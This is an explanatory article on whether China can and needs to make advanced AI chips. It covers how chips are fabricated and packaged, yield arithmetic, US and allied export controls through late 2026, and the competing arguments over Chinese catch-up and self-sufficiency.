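# Can China Make Its Own Advanced AI Chips, and Does It Need To?

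## How an advanced chip is made and what export controls restrict

An AI chip is a processor designed to do very large numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Companies train and run AI models on these chips, and supercomputers for weather, physics and weapons research increasingly use them too. The supply chain for the most capable ones runs through the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. China accounted for about a quarter of world demand for semiconductors in 2019, roughly as much as the United States, and according to the magazine Asterisk, its government has been trying to build an industry to match since the 1980s. Since 2019 the United States and some of its allies have restricted what Chinese firms may buy. The restrictions began with one company and one machine, and by late 2026 they covered chips, memory, factory equipment and rented computing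 power. Whether China can make advanced AI chips and whether it needs to are separate questions, and both are hard to answer without knowing how the chips are made.

### From design to finished package

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, properly called a die, or the finished package that goes into a server. An AI chip is a package that holds one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of memory beside them. Blackwell, a recent generation from the American firm Nvidia, joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of memory, according to the research group Epoch AI. The nearest Chinese equivalent, Huawei's Ascend 950, has two much smaller logic dies.

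Blackwell starts as a design in California. Nvidia, which designs it, owns no fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers). Its engineers write a description of what the circuit should do, and specialised software turns that into a layout of billions of transistors, or tiny switches, and the wires between them. The layout is used to make a set of masks, plates that work rather like photographic negatives, with one or more for each layer of the chip. American firms lead in both design and design software. When Asterisk surveyed the industry in 2022, all three companies that sold the software were in the United States. China has come closest to the frontier in design. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon had chips in production on the 5 nm process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC until American sanctions cut it off. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) ranks Huawei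 first among Chinese designers of AI chips, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin.

The layout then goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia uses TSMC. The foundry begins with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. It coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, and shines light through a mask to print the pattern of one layer. It washes away part of the film and etches the pattern into the material underneath. Then it adds what the layer needs, such as a thin film of metal or insulator, or ions that change how the silicon conducts. Heating the wafer repairs the damage from the ions. The foundry repeats these steps dozens of times, and each new layer has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometres.

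According to Asterisk, TSMC made more than 90% of the most advanced chips in 2022, and South Korean factories made the rest. TSMC relies on tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and the Dutch firm ASML, which sells the machines that print the patterns on chips. Japanese firms also dominate photoresist processing. CEIAS estimates that SMIC, China's leading foundry, is three to five years behind TSMC in its process for logic chips.

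Fetching data from memory often limits an AI chip's speed. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds this up by stacking dies of ordinary working memory, called DRAM, connecting them with vertical wires, and placing the stack right next to the logic die, close enough for thousands of short wires to carry data at once. Nvidia's Blackwell chips get 8 terabytes a second this way. Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The main Chinese maker is CXMT, which had only begun to raise its HBM output in 2026 and which CEIAS places three to four years behind the leaders. In modelling Huawei's production, Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished AI chip.

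The last step is packaging. The logic dies and memory stacks are placed side by side on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring but no circuits of its own, which carries signals between them. Packaging matters more than it used to because a single logic die cannot grow much beyond 850 mm², the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. Designers who want more silicon must join several dies. TSMC plans packages of 5.5 times the maximum die area in 2026 and 14 times in 2028. China is strong in packaging because foreign chip firms spent decades sending assembly work to companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. By 2021 it held almost 40% of the world market for assembly, testing and packaging. But much of that was low-margin work that needed less skill than the rest of the chain, and joining AI dies to HBM is considerably harder.

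### Nodes, transistor density and light

Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing process, or process node, in nanometres, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. The number once matched the length of a real feature on the transistor, but since the 1990s it has been a label that rival firms apply differently. Samsung's 10 nm process packed in about half as many transistors per square millimetre as Intel's 10 nm process. Epoch AI calls SMIC's best process, N+3, a 7 nm node in one place and a 5–7 nm equivalent in another.

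Transistor density is a better guide. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia's Rubin generation uses, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while SMIC's N+3 fits about 113 million. An SMIC die of the same size therefore has room for roughly half as many arithmetic units.

Denser chips also tend to use less energy per computation. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or drains a tiny store of electricity, using energy proportional to C × V², where C is the capacitance (how much charge the transistor and its wiring hold at a given voltage) and V is the voltage. Smaller transistors with shorter wires have less capacitance, and newer ones can usually work at a slightly lower voltage. If a new node cuts capacitance by 30% and voltage by 10%, energy per switch falls to 0.7 × 0.9², or 57% of what it was, so the same electricity can do about 1.75 times as much computing. Because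 the heat that can be removed from a chip package and the power available to a data centre are both limited, energy efficiency often determines how fast a chip can run.

Making transistors smaller improves their power efficiency, but packing them more densely does not by itself provide that gain. Huawei hopes that stacking layers of older transistors will match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, but Epoch AI expects the resulting chip to be less power-efficient than a true 1.4 nm chip.

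What limits the size of a transistor is chiefly lithography, the printing step. A standard formula gives the narrowest line that a single exposure can print:

line width ≈ k × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics take in. The factor k reflects everything else about the process, and 0.3 is a good value in production. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. The best of them hold a film of water between lens and wafer, a technique called immersion lithography, which raises the NA to 1.35. The formula then gives a line about 43 nm wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, and with an NA of 0.33 the line is about 12 nm wide. A fab with only DUV machines can still get below 43 nm by repeating the exposure and etching steps several times for one layer, which is called multipatterning, but every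 extra pass takes machine time and adds chances for error.

EUV light is hard to work with because almost everything absorbs it, including air and glass. The machine therefore works in a vacuum and steers its beam with mirrors, which Zeiss in Germany polishes to near-atomic smoothness. The light comes from a laser hitting droplets of molten tin some 50,000 times a second. ASML is the only company that sells such machines. One cost about $150 million in 2019, and the most advanced weigh 180 tons and are about the size of a school bus. The Dutch government once licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a customer in China, but the licence expired unused in June 2019, and the Dutch have blocked such sales ever since. In June 2026, after a press report that American officials feared one had reached China, ASML denied having sold any there, according to a report carried by Euronext.

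### Why large dies fail more often

Every wafer leaves the fab with flaws: a speck of dust, a broken wire, a layer slightly out of line. The share of dies that work in spite of them is the yield. The simplest model assumes that flaws land at random and that a single one ruins the die it hits. If there are D defects per square centimetre and the die has area A, an average die collects D × A of them, and the probability that a particular die collects none is

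yield = exp(−D × A)

Epoch AI applies this to the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor with a 137 mm² (1.37 cm²) die, and assumes a 70% yield. Solving for D gives −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37, or about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, the yield would be 35% for a 400 mm² die and 12% for an 800 mm² die.

The loss is greater than those percentages alone would indicate, because fewer large dies fit on a wafer to begin with. The counts below use the usual approximation for a 300 mm wafer, allow for waste at the edge, and hold D at 0.26.

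| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone processor | 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | about 320 |
| One logic die of the Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | about 50 |
| One logic die of the older Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | about 14 |
| A die near the maximum size | 800 mm² | 65 | 12% | about 8 |

The largest die has nearly six times the area of the phone processor, but a wafer yields only one-fortieth as many working dies. This probably explains why Huawei has moved to smaller dies. The Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, used two dies of about 665 mm², many of which reportedly came from TSMC. For the Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei cut the dies to about 400 mm² each. At the defect density in the table, a wafer would supply about 7 pairs of the larger dies or 25 pairs of the smaller ones.

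By the same arithmetic, splitting one big die into two gives more working chips, with 25 working pairs of 400 mm² dies instead of 8 working dies of 800 mm². A manufacturer can test the dies before joining them, so it can discard a bad half and keep a good one. But data moves more slowly between dies than within one, and when packaging fails, the manufacturer loses working logic dies and scarce memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages were made successfully in 2024 and 2025.

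The 12% estimate depends heavily on the yield assumed for the phone processor. If that yield were 90%, the formula would give 54% for the 800 mm² die; at 50%, it would give less than 2%. The formula also generally underestimates the yield of large dies. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies undamaged than randomly scattered defects would. Designers also include spare parts, so a die with some defects can still be usable. Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, has 144 processor blocks but needs only 132 of them to work.

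Industry reports nonetheless point the same way. *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, in the Hindustan Times, cites insiders who put the yield of advanced chips made with older lithography tools at about 40%, against a usual 80%. On a 400 mm² die, a 40% yield would mean 0.23 defects per square centimetre, close to the 0.26 above. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, argues in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* that N+3 can produce phone processors of production quality but will not be viable for the much larger dies of data-centre chips. "Not viable" was too strong, since Huawei is mass-producing the Ascend 950 on N+3, which it managed by using smaller dies.

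Phone chips are easier to make in other ways as well. A phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts, compared with hundreds for an AI chip, so heat is a minor problem. It also needs no HBM. Huawei's phones ship in the tens of millions, and yields improve as a production line gains practice. A working phone chip from a Chinese fab is therefore good evidence that the fab can make the transistors, but rather weak evidence that it can make AI chips. A fab with low yields can still produce a chip, but each working one takes more wafers and machine time, so the obstacle is partly finding someone to pay the extra cost.

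### What the controls cover

To ship a listed item or supply a listed buyer, an American firm needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. BIS gives military reasons for its chip rules. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) cites China's drive for an "independent and controllable" chip industry and a world-class military by 2049. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a wider aim of limiting the computing power Chinese companies can get for frontier AI models, including civilian ones.

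Much of the supply chain lies outside the United States, so Washington has needed either allies' cooperation or rules that apply abroad to restrict it. In the first dispute over EUV, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, American officials audited ASML's machine to see whether US-made parts exceeded 25% of its value, the point at which they could have required a licence. The parts did not exceed that share, so the administration had no power to block the sale. It lobbied the Dutch government instead and gave the prime minister a classified intelligence report. BIS has since made heavy use of "foreign direct product" rules, which extend American licensing to goods made abroad with American software, technology or tools.

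The main steps, in order:

- May 2019: the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so that American firms needed a licence to supply it.
- June 2019: ASML's Dutch licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC, expired unused, and the Dutch government did not renew it.
- May 2020: the Commerce Department extended the Huawei restrictions to chips that foreign foundries make to Huawei's designs with American equipment, a change it announced in *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*.
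- October 2022: BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, of items for supercomputers, and of equipment for fabs that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, as it set out in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).
- September 2023: the Dutch government tightened its controls on ASML's better DUV machines after an agreement with Washington and Tokyo, as DutchNews (2026) recounts.
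- October 2023: BIS redrew the thresholds for AI chips, added more chipmaking equipment to the list, and required licences for more countries in order to stop chips reaching China by a detour.
- December 2024: BIS added HBM to the list, along with further chipmaking equipment.
- January 2026: BIS loosened one control, and moved licence requests for certain advanced chips bound for China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
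- November 2026: BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China.
- December 2026: congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills with tighter limits on chips and chipmaking machines to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed when Eastland reported the deal in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

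## Two opposing views on whether China can make advanced chips

One camp holds that China cannot match the leading chipmakers while export controls last, and mostly wants tighter controls. The other holds that China can make the chips it needs, and that each new control makes it do so sooner. Few people on either side dispute how a fab works or what the controls cover. Part of the disagreement is only about wording. The first camp talks about matching Nvidia and TSMC, while the second usually talks about having enough chips, and China could have enough for many purposes while staying years behind. The rest concerns facts, such as how fast a fab improves and how much computing power a frontier AI model needs, and both camps have already made wrong forecasts about such questions.

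### The case that China cannot catch up while controls last

*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) made an early version of this case. At the time, SMIC could make a small number of 14 nm chips and nothing more advanced. Khan and Flynn, both at Georgetown University, thought subsidies might eventually help Chinese fabs reach the frontier, but only with imported machines. Firms from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan held over 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment, while China produced about 2% of it. If the three governments blocked exports, Khan and Flynn argued, China would have almost no chance of building advanced fabs, or of keeping the ones it had running, for many years.

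Much of Khan and Flynn's argument is that China would struggle to hire people who know how to make chipmaking tools. SMIC had advanced partly by hiring perhaps a thousand engineers from Taiwan's chip industry. But Taiwan has no significant toolmaking industry to recruit from, and once the three governments controlled the tools, their own experts would break the law by taking that knowledge to China. They added that central planners allocate money badly, that the machines are extremely complex and that the established firms had a long head start. They also had a precedent in Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that Washington put under strict controls in 2018 while it was fitting out a $6 billion fab. American and Dutch suppliers withdrew their staff at once, and Jinhua halted production.

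Lithography requires the most know-how. In *Chips and China*, a Stratechery essay published three weeks after the October 2022 controls, Ben Thompson pointed out that China would have to re-create ASML and the more than 800 suppliers to its EUV machine, including the mirror maker Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf. ASML began the EUV project around 2001 and needed money from Intel, TSMC and Samsung in 2012 to finish it. TSMC did not use EUV for the critical layers of a chip until 2020. Analysts at the market research firm TrendForce, quoted in Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026), see real Chinese progress in etching, cleaning and polishing equipment, but call lithography the main remaining hurdle.

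More recent versions of the case calculate the computing power a country adds by multiplying the performance of each chip by the number of chips. Export controls reduce both. Without EUV, China can't pack transistors as densely, which limits each chip's performance, while low yields and a shortage of HBM limit how many chips it can finish. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the computing power, for a total of less than 4% of Nvidia's. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gave the Senate Banking Committee a lower figure in June. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that Huawei would produce 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States. Feith conceded that China has excellent engineers and enormous energy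 resources, but he expects computing power to decide the contest.

Nvidia's chips keep improving, which makes it harder for Huawei to catch up. Huawei plans to double the performance of its AI chips with each of the next two generations. Even if it succeeds, Epoch AI's analysts expect its chip due in late 2028 only to approach the performance of one Nvidia released in late 2024. Like Huawei, Nvidia is stacking its logic dies, and it starts with denser silicon.

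The last step in the case is that a four-year delay may matter more in AI than in most industries. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said he was undecided and playing devil's advocate, put this to Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, in April 2026. The American AI company Anthropic had just announced Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security holes in operating systems and browsers. Anthropic kept it from general release so that American companies could patch their software first. Patel argued that if a Chinese lab with more chips had built such a model earlier, nobody would have had that time to patch, and that a state that can run a million automated hackers is more dangerous than one that can run a thousand. He granted that China would probably out-manufacture everybody in the end, but he was worried about the "few critical years" before then.

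*Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds (Rhodium Group, December 2026), attributes a more sweeping version of this view to Anthropic and many of Washington's technology hawks. In this version, if AI systems begin building their own successors without human help, the country in front at that moment may pull away, and a lead in computing power would matter most just before then. Supporters add that the United States can risk slowing its own AI development for safety's sake only if China slows too. Goujon and Reynolds think full self-improvement is not yet possible but may be near. For them, the fundamental question is whether it would bring a sudden break or a gradual gain.

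Feith also rejected the objection that bans push China to become self-reliant. He said Beijing built up high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance began before the chip rules. In his view, China is struggling in AI chips because controls "deny time, tools, know-how, and scale", and relaxing them would subsidise the Chinese industry.

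This argument assumes effective controls, but Feith spent much of his testimony on gaps in the existing ones. Dutch and Japanese firms still sell China chipmaking tools, components and servicing, and American firms ship to China from offshore sites. The claim that China cannot catch up under strict controls is therefore partly a prediction, because nobody has fully tried such controls.

### The case that China can, and that controls help it

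The best-known advocate of the opposing case is Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation*. He had a large financial interest in the question. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), he valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year and said that Washington's ban on the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier rules, had forced a $5.5 billion write-off. But he had been making the argument for years. According to Fortune (2026), he warned during the Biden administration that China would respond to controls by developing its own advanced chips.

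The argument begins with the customers Nvidia lost to Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market went from 95% to zero, Huang said in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). By May 2026 he was describing Huawei and others as "flourishing in our absence", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote that November of a "virtuous cycle" in which AI companies buy domestic chips and the chipmakers put the profits into research. Its example was SMIC, whose third-quarter profit had more than doubled in a year. In 2022, Thompson had pointed to another benefit. TSMC improved partly because Apple and Nvidia were demanding customers who worked through each new process with it, and the sanctions turned Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu into customers of that kind for the Chinese industry.

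Making more wafers also helps engineers find the sources of defects, and large dies gain the most when defects fall. Under the simple yield model, cutting the defect density from 0.26 to 0.13 per square centimetre would raise the yield of a 400 mm² die from 35% to 59% on the same machines. A protected market gives SMIC wafers to learn on, and state money covers the cost of bad ones. Thompson noted that Intel couldn't get yields high enough to make money on chips of this class with DUV machines, which would matter much less to a government that wanted the chips for its army.

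Beijing can also direct demand. According to TrendForce, it approves new fabs only if they use a minimum share of Chinese equipment, which gives Chinese toolmakers captive customers as well. Tom's Hardware reported that domestic AI chip vendors face pressure to cover up to 80% of Chinese demand. In a 2020 speech that Pottinger (2023) quotes, Xi Jinping said he wanted other countries' supply chains to rely on China, as a "deterrent capability" against anyone who might cut it off.

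Huang says that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and that holding such people back "just spurs them to be even greater". This argument has some force for software and chip design, but less for fabs, because AI researchers do not make EUV optics. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, the run failed even though Huawei sent its own engineers. Epoch AI's analysts are skeptical of Chinese parity, but they accept that more such attempts would expose the faults in Huawei's software and help to fix them.

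Finally, the chips may not need to be very good. Huang told Patel that "7nm chips are plenty good", roughly equal to Hopper, the Nvidia generation on which AI companies had trained most current models. (TSMC made Hopper on a 5 nm-class process, so he somewhat overstated China's position.) Where one chip is too weak, a buyer can connect more of them. Huawei does this in a system that links 384 chips and draws nearly four times the power of Nvidia's comparable one, but China has electricity to spare. Huang also argued that transistors explain little of the recent progress. By his account, they improved by about 75% from Hopper to Blackwell while performance rose fifty-fold, so other improvements contributed a factor of nearly 29. Much of that came from design and software, which export controls hardly affect, but some came from faster memory, which BIS has controlled since December 2024.

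Patel had two good replies. If China has spare electricity and too few chips, each chip that Nvidia sells there adds to Chinese computing power. And if Chinese firms want Nvidia's chips because they are better, it is odd to claim that those firms would do just as well without them. Huang said that people use what they have when nothing better is available. He accepted that sales would give China more computing power ("So what?"). He worried that if Nvidia stayed out, China's chip industry would gain the scale to develop its own platform, and Chinese AI models, free for anyone to use, would run best on Huawei's hardware in India, Africa and the Middle East.

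Others make parts of this case with less confidence. According to *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, ASML's expansion plans assumed that China would become independent in making chips. That independence would not extend to chipmaking tools, since ASML expected to sell the machines. The company told investors to expect over 1.5 million wafers a month of surplus, inefficient capacity worldwide by 2030 as countries built their own fabs. CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* compares China to Japan and South Korea, which the United States also failed to keep out of chipmaking, but the comparison covers only basic chips. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed controls that the United States imposes alone. ITIF (2020) wanted Washington to drop a control once the item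 was no longer exclusive, since buyers could then go elsewhere.

Khan and Flynn had accepted part of the argument in 2020. They wanted democracies to keep selling China finished chips for peaceful commercial use, because a ban would give Chinese fabs the home market, and they advised delaying chip controls until controls on chipmaking tools had shrunk those fabs. Thompson complained to Huang in 2025 that Washington had done the reverse, restricting chips while China kept buying chipmaking equipment. So a person can believe that ASML is a chokepoint and still think that banning Nvidia's chips was a mistake.

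### Forecasts that failed

In 2020, Khan and Flynn expected the Dutch ban on EUV machines to keep Chinese fabs from getting beyond 7 nm. Six years later, SMIC's best process is still at 7 nm or only slightly past it. Their forecast of scale was much less accurate. They expected the controls they proposed to cut China's share of world fab capacity, weighted by number of transistors, from 3% to 0.2%. But those controls included a ban on immersion DUV machines, and SMIC reportedly had well over 30 advanced ones by 2023.

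People who doubted SMIC could make 7 nm chips in quantity were less accurate. After Huawei put one in a phone in 2023, some commentators estimated the yield at 10%, which Dylan Patel and colleagues called nonsense at the time. The yield formula supports them. On a phone-sized die of 137 mm², a 10% yield means about 1.7 defects per square centimetre, and at that rate only about one 400 mm² die in 800 would work. Huawei could not be mass-producing the Ascend 950, which has two such dies in each chip, at a yield close to that.

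Huawei has also made more AI chips than skeptics expected. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an Epoch AI newsletter, Blablová and Rahman (2025) reported that Huawei was aiming for 400,000 AI chips in 2025 and thought the true number might be lower. Epoch AI now estimates 800,000, though many contained foreign dies and memory. Blablová and Rahman were too optimistic about China's memory bandwidth, which they thought might catch up as soon as the next generation of chips. They estimated that Chinese bandwidth was growing 24% a year against 13% elsewhere, but at those rates China would need about ten years to close Nvidia's 2.5-fold lead. Huawei's next chip, the 950PR, has half the bandwidth of the one before it.

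Forecasts of rapid Chinese success have also fallen short. In September 2023, Dylan Patel and colleagues, who thought the existing controls had failed and wanted much stricter ones, predicted that SMIC would be making large single dies for AI within two years. Instead, Huawei reportedly got many of its large dies from TSMC, then switched to smaller ones. Patel and colleagues also expected a true 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026, made on a process with over 130 million transistors per square millimetre. SMIC's N+3 has 113 million, and Epoch AI expects its denser successor to reach Huawei's AI chips in late 2028. Patel and colleagues further calculated that 30,000 wafers a month could supply over 10 million dies the size of Nvidia's H100 in a year, even if half of them failed. That may have been a fair estimate for logic dies, but Huawei ran short of memory, which nobody was restricting when the forecast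 was written.

China's best-known missed target for chips comes from Made in China 2025, the industrial plan Beijing published in 2015, which called for 70% self-sufficiency by 2025. CNAS's *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020) describes the aim as weaning China off foreign semiconductor manufacturing. Khan and Flynn estimated the share at about 15% for 2018 by dividing $24 billion of Chinese chip revenue by $155 billion of consumption. They warned that the consumption figure includes chips later exported inside devices, so the true share was higher. Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022) reports that Chinese firms supplied only about 6% of the chips the country's consumer electronics industry needed. TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, even with Nvidia largely shut out.

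Judging by this record, doubters have tended to underestimate what SMIC can make at all, while believers have underestimated how long it takes to make those chips in volume and the need for the other components in the package.

### Where the two views part

The stakes are large even for people who agree on the policy. Rhodium Group estimates that under strict enforcement, computing power installed in the United States would be 17 times what Chinese firms can reach in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, and 5 times if it grows fast. The disagreement comes down to these questions:

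- How dense a chip can SMIC print without EUV machines, and what share of its large dies will work? Huang thinks it obvious that China will move past 7 nm.
- Which part runs out first? SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's capacity for logic dies to be ample for a large domestic demand, while Epoch AI finds that memory sets the limit until about 2028 and weak chips set it afterwards.
- Can a large number of weaker chips, with cheap electricity, replace a smaller number of strong ones? The answer may differ between training a frontier model and serving it to millions of users.
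- Do bans make Chinese firms learn faster, or would Beijing have paid for the same industry anyway? Made in China 2025 came four years before the first restrictions on Huawei.
- If China makes its own chips on imported machines, how much independence has it gained, and can it build the machines?
- Would Chinese developers stay with Nvidia if they could buy its chips freely? Dwarkesh Patel doubted it, because selling Teslas and iPhones in China did not stop Chinese firms from building successful rivals.
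- How long does a lead in computing power have to last before it matters, and does it matter more as AI systems take over AI research?

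## The view that China might not bother

Both camps assume that China wants to make the best AI chips, and argue about whether it can. A third view is that China may not want to, or at least not badly, because it has cheaper ways to get computing power and better uses for its engineers, even though it could build advanced processors if it spent enough. Hardly anyone holds the whole view, but five separate arguments support it. Most come from Chinese academics and American China specialists who also say that China is building its own chips anyway, or ought to.

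### Buying and renting cost less

China once had a heated debate about whether to build its own ships. One side argued that buying ships was better than building them, and that chartering was better still. Yao Yang, an economist at Peking University, describes the debate in Caixin's *Do’s and Don’ts for China’s Tech Self-Sufficiency Dream* (2021). He says the side that favored chartering was right if only cost is considered. The builders won, and Yao thinks the result proved them right. He wrote that China made around 80% of the world's vessels, though industry counts at the time were nearer half.

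Xi Jinping brought up the same idea when he visited China's airliner manufacturer in 2014. According to *Xi calls for large aircraft to boost power* (Zhao, 2014), he recalled the old advice to rent planes first, buy them second and make them last, and told the engineers, "we have reversed this notion." China thus rejected the rent-first position for both ships and aircraft.

The view that China might not bother making its own chips is an inference from cost, since no prominent Chinese official argues for it today. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, estimated in 2023 that after decades of state support, companies headquartered in China produced only about 6.6% of the chips the country consumed, by value. That is less than $13 billion of a market worth $192.5 billion in 2021.

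The argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that a country gains by specialising in whatever it gives up least to make, even if foreigners are better at making everything. In an invented example, a thousand workers abroad can make either 100 AI chips or 100 batteries in a year, while a thousand workers in China can make either 20 chips or 80 batteries. China gives up four batteries for each chip it makes, while foreigners give up only one. Both sides gain from trade at any price between one and four batteries per chip. If the price is two, the Chinese workers can make 80 batteries and swap them for 40 chips, twice as many as they could have made. The foreign workers make 100 chips, sell 40 and end up with 60 chips and 80 batteries. Without trade, they could have made only 40 batteries alongside 60 chips.

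Both sides gain, but not necessarily equally. A column in the South China Morning Post gives the iPhone as an example. Apple designs it and keeps most of the profit, while Foxconn assembles it for a slim margin.

The example also assumes that productivity stays fixed. If Chinese workers learned to make more than 40 chips a year, buying chips at two batteries each would no longer make sense. Yao thinks that workers learn such skills through trade, and that China learned to make advanced equipment partly by assembling imported components. He therefore wants homemade technology as a backup, "like a spare tire", and warns against repeating the Third Front, a defence-driven industrial programme of the 1960s and 1970s. China treated that backup plan as its main one, at great expense. But even Yao calls building China's own technology "necessary and imperative".

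### Most chips are old ones

Cars, home appliances and medical devices run mostly on legacy or mature chips, usually defined as 28 nm or older. The technology analyst Paul Triolo says in South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* that "most of the basic military systems" do too. According to Federation of American Scientists' *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War*, about 70% of chips made worldwide are not advanced. In Peking University's *One-Two Punch for Innovation* (2021), Yao advised China to aim at chips above 10 nm, which he said made up 80% of world consumption.

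Lu Feng, also a professor at Peking University, goes further in his 2023 essay *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*. He writes that processes below 10 nm made up only 2% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2021. He says car chips mostly use 28, 45 or 65 nm processes, and aerospace engineers still use some chips with features measured in microns, or thousands of nanometres.

Counting chips understates the value of the advanced ones, which by Lu's account brought in half of TSMC's revenue that year. The argument also covers only some of what Beijing wants. A 65 nm chip is good enough for a missile, but training a large language model on such chips would cost too much. Lu himself wants China to go beyond 28 nm. He wants it to start with a 28 nm production line that uses no foreign equipment, because he thinks that is feasible, then build a 14 nm line, and so on, with firms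 learning from each generation what they need for the next.

### The leading edge keeps moving

If the best foundries introduce a new process every two or three years, and a competitor copying them needs three years to build a fab and get it working, even a perfect copy of today's best fab would open about a generation behind. China has had this experience. According to Asterisk, administrative delays slowed the state's chip projects from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s while foreign firms moved ahead, and later piecemeal investment produced factories that were outdated almost as soon as they opened.

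Ye Tianchun, a leading figure in the Chinese chip industry, comes closest to concluding that China should stop chasing the most advanced processes. In Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leader asks companies to focus on building innovations*, he advises Chinese companies to work on older processes and better chip architecture instead of following TSMC into the "nanometer race." According to the article, almost 80% of the 12 million wafers TSMC makes each year use older processes.

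Lu instead concluded from the same failures that China should stop importing production lines and develop its own abilities. Two of the state projects, 908 and 909, imported fairly advanced lines through joint ventures, but the Chinese partners did not learn enough from them to keep up. Project 909 then switched to developing its own technology and became Hua Hong, now one of China's two largest foundries. An older fab can also stay useful for a long time. TSMC was still expanding its 28 nm capacity in 2021, about ten years after it introduced the process.

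### Using AI may matter more than leading it

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, made the fullest case for this view to a US House committee in April 2026. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (Chan, 2026), he said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can match people at most intellectual work. If computing power and a race to general intelligence were all that mattered, he said, the United States would have the decisive advantage.

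Chan described several ways Chinese labs save computing power. In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network works on each piece of text. Quantization stores the model's numbers less precisely, and going from 16 bits to 4 cuts their memory use to a quarter. Distillation trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Chinese labs also publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Such adoption uses few Chinese chips, because foreign companies can run the models on their own hardware.

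Some Chinese commentators agree. Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* summarises an argument that China need not put breakthroughs ("0 to 1") first, because its comparative advantage lies in scaling up applications. In Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (November 2026), the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang expects the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last "for quite some time", but thinks China could match or beat the United States in making practical AI affordable. *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (Kumar, 2025) also argues that China can compete without American chips, but because it is building its own.

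The weakness in this view is that wide adoption also takes computing power. Every factory or hospital that uses a model in China needs chips to run it. Efficient methods help American labs too, and those labs have more chips to use them on. Distillation works only while someone else has a better model to copy. Chan himself said that Chinese labs concentrate on efficiency "largely out of necessity". They are short of money as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

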